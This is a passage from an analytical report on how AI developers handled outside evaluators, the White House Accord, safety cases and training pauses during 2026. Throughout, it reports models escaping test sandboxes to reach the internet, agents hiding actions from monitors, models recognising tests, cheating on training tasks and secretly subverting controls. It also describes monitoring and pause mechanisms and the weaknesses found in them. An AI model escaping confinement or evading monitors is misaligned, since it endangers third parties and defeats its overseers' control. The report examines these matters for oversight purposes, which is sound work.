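Anthropic defended the arrangement by citing urgency, and said that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. It also valued Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Both points are fair, but Accenture still has a conflict of interest. It earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so a damning report on Anthropic could hurt its sales. The 737 MAX showed how badly a check can go when the checkers depend on the product's maker.

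The second agreement was much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as still off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

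Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six METR evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company worries that details of a model's architecture could leak, because METR also works with its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff cannot see the team's material, even if they work on other Anthropic projects. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

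Anthropic's terms were less open at first. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and disclose any limits on access. Evaluators have some bargaining power if they can refuse to take part and explain why publicly.

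Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the top of three tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Until it does, it can stop SecureBio from publishing its opinion on one of the company's gravest risks.

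### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a separate job. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors would get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

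Apollo's task is the most ambitious. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will examine. The first is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert controls, which Apollo can check against records of what the training rewarded. The second is that strong tests do not provoke subversion, the third is that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and the fourth is that a model planning it would reveal its plan in its written reasoning. If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the others is weaker too, because much of it comes from reading that reasoning.

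METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. It can examine copies of the model saved at different points, and records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors caught. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

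Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a business that OpenAI might buy is still an odd choice to audit OpenAI.

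The table compares the main agreements. A dash marks a term without a reliable source.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Tests of models and safeguards | Four claims about models subverting controls | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Models' internal workings during training |
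| Length | — | — | Four months | Six weeks | — | — |
| Team | Six people | — | Six people | OpenAI approves each member | — | — |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share freely | Direct | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | — | — |
| Internal messages | Systems access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | — | No access to Slack | No access to Slack | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
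| Who pays | METR | Anthropic | — | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | METR takes no money from AI companies | — |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | — | Confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish unwelcome findings | Yes, without approval | Narrower than METR's | Yes, with limits on using what staff say | Yes, but only about released models | After redaction | After redaction |

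### The promise of employee-like access

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking readers to imagine being an employee under those conditions.

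Slack messages matter because people write them before they know anyone will ask about them. An assessor reading the messages of the team that noticed OpenAI's agents communicating in May might have asked what was going on, but one limited to selected documents and approved colleagues would have needed to know what to ask for.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees with the critics about the wording, saying that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". For six weeks from early December, its staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the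 refusals affected its conclusions.

One restriction in the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving people, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The public would learn of it only if OpenAI disclosed it or later released the model.

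METR's work at OpenAI will also be less extensive than METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Mother Jones found. The proposal said investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objects that an investigation is not independent when the company has the final say over much of it and each assessor works under different terms.

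OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

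This reply is partly right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not settled the details. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. In one respect OpenAI is more open than Anthropic, since it allows assessors to see source code, while Anthropic keeps its models' architecture off limits.

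The claim about standards is weaker. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluations. METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has itself published guidance on making such evaluations trustworthy, which recommends that reports state exactly what claim a test was meant to support. These documents are not a settled set of rules, but Anthropic faced the same gaps in October and still gave METR roughly the same access as its own staff. The lack of a settled standard can explain why OpenAI's four agreements differ from one another, but not why all four fall short of what its chief executive had explicitly promised.

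Mowshowitz reaches a similar view but gives OpenAI more credit than most critics do. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, and he thinks the programme plausibly meets its commitments under the White House Accord. But OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge, which looks to him like a retreat from that pledge. ITPro reported on the programme in the same week that California sued OpenAI over the summer's accidents, and it sees political pressure behind the programme. No law required the agreements. Whether OpenAI grants broader access in 2027, when press attention may have faded, will be better evidence of its willingness to accept outside checks than the announcement was.

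### Three dismissals

In October, after the promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its programme, he called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

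Korbak knows better than most people what investigators need, because his job was to help them get it. He is also in a public dispute with OpenAI, which fired him. He accuses the company of a retreat, but OpenAI says that November's agreements are a first phase and that access will grow. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, and their timing alone cannot show that OpenAI punished anyone for supporting outside checks.

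Even so, they may affect what evaluators hear. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A company can legitimately want to keep an offhand remark from being reported as fact, but a worried engineer might not speak if OpenAI had to know about the conversation. American pilots can report to NASA without telling their airline, but Apollo cannot offer OpenAI's staff a similar option.

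### Six people and a few million pages

METR is well funded for a non-profit but much smaller than the companies it examines. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in less than ten hours, and it has nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator in its offices.

Anthropic justified giving independent researchers employee-level access with a comparison it admitted was imperfect: regulators put examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, since large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent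 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and suggests watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, whereas METR cannot make a company change anything. Its main power is to publish, which can embarrass the company.

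More people would not solve everything, because the methods are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to draw conclusions about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate when they cover groups of agents instead of a single model. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues add in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an evaluator now has to study everything an agent did, since it may have reached the right answer by a forbidden shortcut. This work is expensive. Running several agents through one benchmark of hacking skill cost tens of thousands of dollars, not including the engineers' pay.

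An evaluator short of money and staff could accept help from the company it evaluates, but this would weaken its independence. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, still questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. His doubt is reasonable, since evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom have known one another for years. But it is hard to reconcile with the fact that METR has published weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. METR accepted free use of a model from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Transluce will let OpenAI cover its computing costs. Such help is hard to avoid when only the developer can run the model.

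Evaluators can lose their independence by relying on a company for access as well as for money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an organisation that depends on privileged access may hesitate to write something that would end it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy from accounting, where a public board oversees the firms that audit American listed companies and can discipline them. A similar body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for lax work, which would give auditors a reason to be strict even when it displeases their clients. Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight.

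### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended part of this to companies that had made no such pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the single page on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to stop them from getting into computer systems without permission.
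2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix them when they do not.
3. An independent external auditor to assess whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the process and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The design resembles how large companies check their accounts. Each layer checks the one before, and directors who do not run the business get reports from someone outside it. If the AI companies carried it out well, an internal team would find it harder to hide a warning like the one OpenAI missed in May.

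Nobody can enforce the Accord, though. The signatories agreed to it voluntarily, and its only statement on legislation is that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". President Trump called it self-policing. Each company picks its own auditor, who checks whether the company's controls operate properly, which is an easier question than whether they are strong enough. The certification of chemical companies under Responsible Care had the same weakness. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires them to be made public.

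The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those standards could give auditors the common benchmark they lack, but Crowell & Moring warns that setting them jointly may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

For two months the Accord had no timetable. On 3 December members of the government's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates, as Reuters reported from a White House statement:

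| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

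These dates make the Accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask on January 1 who each company's auditor is. But the order is odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards the auditors would presumably apply. The wording on the board committee is also softer than the rest, since the companies only "aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

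OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. They probably do, but they are a poor substitute for the auditor it describes. Transluce's pilot will end around mid-January, and Apollo's covers four claims about one kind of danger. An auditor of OpenAI's controls would need to stay on and also cover theft, misuse and biological threats. METR's placement at Anthropic, on the published terms, comes closer to the second of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, because METR can report on the company's practices in general.

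### The companies that have done least

Google and Meta have opened their work to outsiders less than Anthropic and OpenAI have, but more than other developers. Both made a real concession in the spring of 2026, before the summer's accidents put the industry under pressure, by letting METR study their best internal models and see how they used them internally. But since October 2025, METR has reviewed particular models and company risk reports only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

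xAI has done less than any other developer that signed the Accord. Elon Musk, who runs it, publicly backed Amodei's essay in September, in which embedded evaluators were the first step. But xAI was not among the four developers that METR named as having opened their internal models to it that spring. It also failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, so outsiders have neither an inspector's word for its precautions nor much of its own.

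Nvidia signed too, although its main business is selling chips to the other signatories. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. That is sensible advice, but it leaves the judgement to the company and does not protect against a model that escapes during a test.

Mistral and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, did not sign the Accord, so none of its dates applies to them. Some of these companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone test the finished product, often more freely than an invited evaluator could, but outsiders still cannot see how the company trained the model, what happened during training, or what worried its staff at the time.

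## Do AI companies stop when they cannot show a model is safe?

Embedded evaluators can publish what they find, but none of the agreements announced in 2026 lets an evaluator halt a training run or block a release. An aviation authority has that kind of power over aircraft. A similar system for AI would need a standard for models to meet, evidence that a particular model meets it, and someone other than the developer with the power to refuse approval.

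Aviation regulators also keep a new design on the ground when its tests are inconclusive. Under a typical AI safety framework, the developer proceeds unless it finds a dangerous capability, so it may proceed with a model whose tests were inconclusive.

### A certificate for a model

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how an approval regime for frontier AI could work, using the FAA's type certification as its main model. Any company that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to go through four steps:

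1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator confirms that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, and only then authorises training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
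3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and which precautions must continue afterwards.

The regulator could therefore say no before training as well as before release.

*Certified Safe* uses the history of American drug regulation to explain why a company's own tests are not enough. In 1937 a drug company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell, then sold it across the country. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the regulator only 60 days to reject one. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly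 abroad.

Some obstacles to the proposed AI regime would be familiar to other regulators. A developer might use an unapproved model internally, a computing-power threshold might cover harmless models, and the paperwork might slow American firms down. The scientific obstacles are harder. Nobody has a complete list of the requirements a safe model should meet, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

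### Why no airworthiness standard exists

Engineers can calculate much of an aircraft's behaviour before it is built, but AI developers learn what a model can do largely by training and testing it. *Certified Safe* describes abilities, such as solving difficult mathematics problems, that appeared suddenly as models grew. A regulator who wrote all the requirements in advance would have to guess at such abilities, so under the proposed regime the regulator writes the requirements during training.

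Testing can also prove little. To be 95 per cent confident that a model takes a forbidden action in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need to run about three million independent tests without a single failure. A model with a failure rate of p passes n such tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still about 5 per cent when p is one in a million and n is three million. The developer's confidence would also extend only to tasks like the ones it had tested.

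Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it recognises that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt.

AI models also change quickly, and evidence about one may not hold for the next. Anthropic released a new model in September 2026 and two more in November, whereas an aircraft type may fly for decades.

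In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building models that pass successive capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. To measure capability, they suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always assigns the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions give a lower score.

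OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores on this measure are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

Developers therefore can't yet prove that a frontier model is safe, but they can still decide whether to proceed without proof.

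### Safety cases

The safety case is the companies' own counterpart to certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use such arguments to decide whether to develop a system as well as whether to deploy it. As in aviation, the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to argue that the system is safe instead of waiting for signs of danger.

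Anthropic had made a similar promise for one kind of risk, models that pursue the wrong goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from such models and explains how the company had reduced them.

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

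The guidelines are fairly specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes recommendations to:

- stop rewarding models that cheat on training tasks
- measure how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which training must stop
- use copies of the model saved during training to attack the test environment and find its gaps
- keep records that neither agents nor staff can later alter
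- monitor runs live, with a system that alerts someone and pauses a run automatically

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by staff or customers. But by 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before its release to customers.

OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that each risk has research leaders who report to the company's head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training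 After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

OpenAI has also not asked for an outside authority to decide whether its models can be deployed. Its June policy blueprint proposed a federal body to evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Under a similar arrangement in aviation, the FAA could advise an aircraft maker but could not stop it from flying its planes.

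### Promises to stop, and their conditions

When AI companies first promised to stop, the prospect was still hypothetical. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. METR found that other early frameworks also set conditions for halting development, and the Seoul commitments of 2024 included one.

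Anthropic replaced its pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore now depends on Anthropic's lead as well as on its own safeguards, which the company could control.

OpenAI had already made its promise depend partly on what its rivals did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI said it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its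 adoption of some measures "may depend on" whether other organisations took similar ones.

Google's reason was that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them. This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless developer, so a second developer's caution may change very little. It is a poor argument about models that escape or attack strangers, because one developer's carelessness does not make another's agents less harmful, and OpenAI's agents would have been just as dangerous to Hugging Face if every other company had been reckless.

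Critics think these clauses make the promises meaningless. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches recalls describing one Anthropic offer, to slow down if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That goes too far for OpenAI's clause, which requires a public announcement that would embarrass the company. But the clauses do let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. If an aircraft manufacturer sold an uncertified plane, the aviation authority would ground it and leave the rules for other manufacturers unchanged. No authority does the same for AI companies, which is the best argument for their clauses.

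### The stops of 2026

Developers stopped several times in 2026, despite these escape clauses. In every case in the table, the developer itself decided to stop and chose when to resume. A dash marks a detail without a reliable source.

| Stop | Length | Scope | Cause | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Release of one model | — | Release |
| OpenAI restricts its research computers | From July | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in | Limited use resumed quickly, then job by job |
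| OpenAI pauses work on Astra | From 7 August | Internal work that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical ability to hack | Job by job |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Latest models meant for release | Break-in and Astra's abilities | Resumed after stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run | Until 28 August | One reinforcement learning run | Need for more evidence about safeguards and alignment | Run began |
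| Anthropic pauses risky training and outside tests | Several weeks for the training, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside tests of hacking skill | Break-ins during tests | — |
| Meta delays a Muse model | — | Release of one model | Safety and security concerns | — |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use with tools | An agent reached the internet during training | Resumed after tests and repairs |
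| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From September | Planned October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised task | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Pretraining, the first stage of training | Security of the weights and alignment | Planned for January |

OpenAI's August pauses came closest to aviation's rule about doubt, because the company didn't wait for proof that its Astra model was dangerous. On 7 August it said that it "couldn't rule out" a Critical ability in Astra, meaning the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It then stopped the work that did not meet its stricter controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports.

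OpenAI introduced a similar rule for individual training runs. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to staff, whom the company expects to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, and says that stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

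But the August pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model two days later, with stronger safeguards. The pauses gave OpenAI time to build those safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged them sufficient.

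John Strand, who would later welcome METR's arrival at Anthropic, doubted in August that developers could police themselves. He pointed out that they had been warning others about the need for safeguards for more than a year without putting them in place. Nick Mo, who runs another security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that models whose weights anyone can download already have similar abilities, and that criminals use versions without safeguards. If he is right, holding back one model protects the public less than it appears to, though it still prevents that model from escaping during a test.

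### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents attack the restricted environments they ran in. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

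The search evidently found real dangers, so the pause served a practical purpose. But OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before it announced this on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in its monitoring. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. After a grounding, an aviation authority would normally inspect the repair before the aircraft flew again.

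GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a release because of its test results. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the model, and in November OpenAI cited it as one held back until the company could meet its safety standards. The decision left OpenAI without a planned product, though perhaps not for long, since Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2026.

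### A delay that outsiders cannot easily see

Anthropic's longest stop came before the summer's accidents. According to Tech Trenches, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his account, written months later, is accurate, this was the strongest voluntary act of caution in the table.

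On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

The company also reassigned staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved and that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were following. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These measures are costly, and the reassigned employees can't work on new capabilities in the meantime.

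Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could know whether the delay happened, since nobody had seen the original November date. It accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could probably also check the dates and publish what they found. Outsiders would still rely on Anthropic to decide when its safeguards were good enough.

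Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A provider of stock indexes was also adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic kept releasing products throughout, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it held some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI defended their releases by saying they had planned to slow the pace, not to stop.

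None of the stops in the table took a model away from people already using it. BOAC withdrew Comets that were already in passenger service, whereas AI developers mostly paused models that had not yet earned any money. The Commerce Department's order in June did cut off existing users of two Anthropic models, but the company had no choice.

### The call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved swarm might do, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

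Amodei distinguished pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His first step was embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it.

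He also explained why he did not support a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This reasonably explains what a pause would be for, though developers could have used the earlier years to build the secure test environments they lacked in July.

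Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was also supportive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, while critics feared that tighter rules would reduce competition and strengthen the established companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its own model. Praising the essay did not commit the other chief executives to anything, so what they did later matters more. OpenAI paused training again within about a week, but an escape had just forced it to decide whether to pause.

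In November Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Anthropic began a voluntary 14-day wait, which it called an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable. The two are hard to separate because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

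The delay also looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR estimated in the autumn that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, which it did not, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that AI can be made safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He argues that a careful company can influence its rivals to adopt better practices, and that it has more influence when it leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the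 Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's best practices still "woefully inadequate", and so thinks this influence doesn't justify speeding up the field. They disagree mainly about how safe careful work can make a very powerful model, which nobody can yet measure.

### Can a company stop alone?

OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. It argued that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. Amodei also wants developers to coordinate so that they can slow down without giving up their commercial advantage.

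The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop alone for a while. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks and Anthropic's six-week delay are well within such a gap. Only the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos may have used up much of a lead. The pauses therefore seem short enough for a developer to make without losing its lead, and none of them tested whether a company would keep waiting after a rival had overtaken it.

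A safety problem won't necessarily fit the same schedule, as BOAC found when it returned its Comets to service too soon. If an AI developer found a fault that took a year to understand, both the need to stop and the argument against stopping while its competitors continued would be much stronger.

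## Do AI companies seek binding rules or resist them?

OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a disadvantage because its competitors might be less careful. A developer that believes this should want a law that makes its competitors careful too. In the earlier example of two firms sharing a market, a large enough fine left both richer. American aviation companies reasoned similarly when they asked for federal rules in the 1920s. If a developer blames its rivals for its haste but opposes laws that would restrain them, the public can reasonably doubt its excuse.

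A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, since a badly written safety law may impose burdens without making anyone safer. Its record over several bills is better evidence of whether it resists binding rules, especially when considered with the alternatives it proposed and the political efforts it funded.

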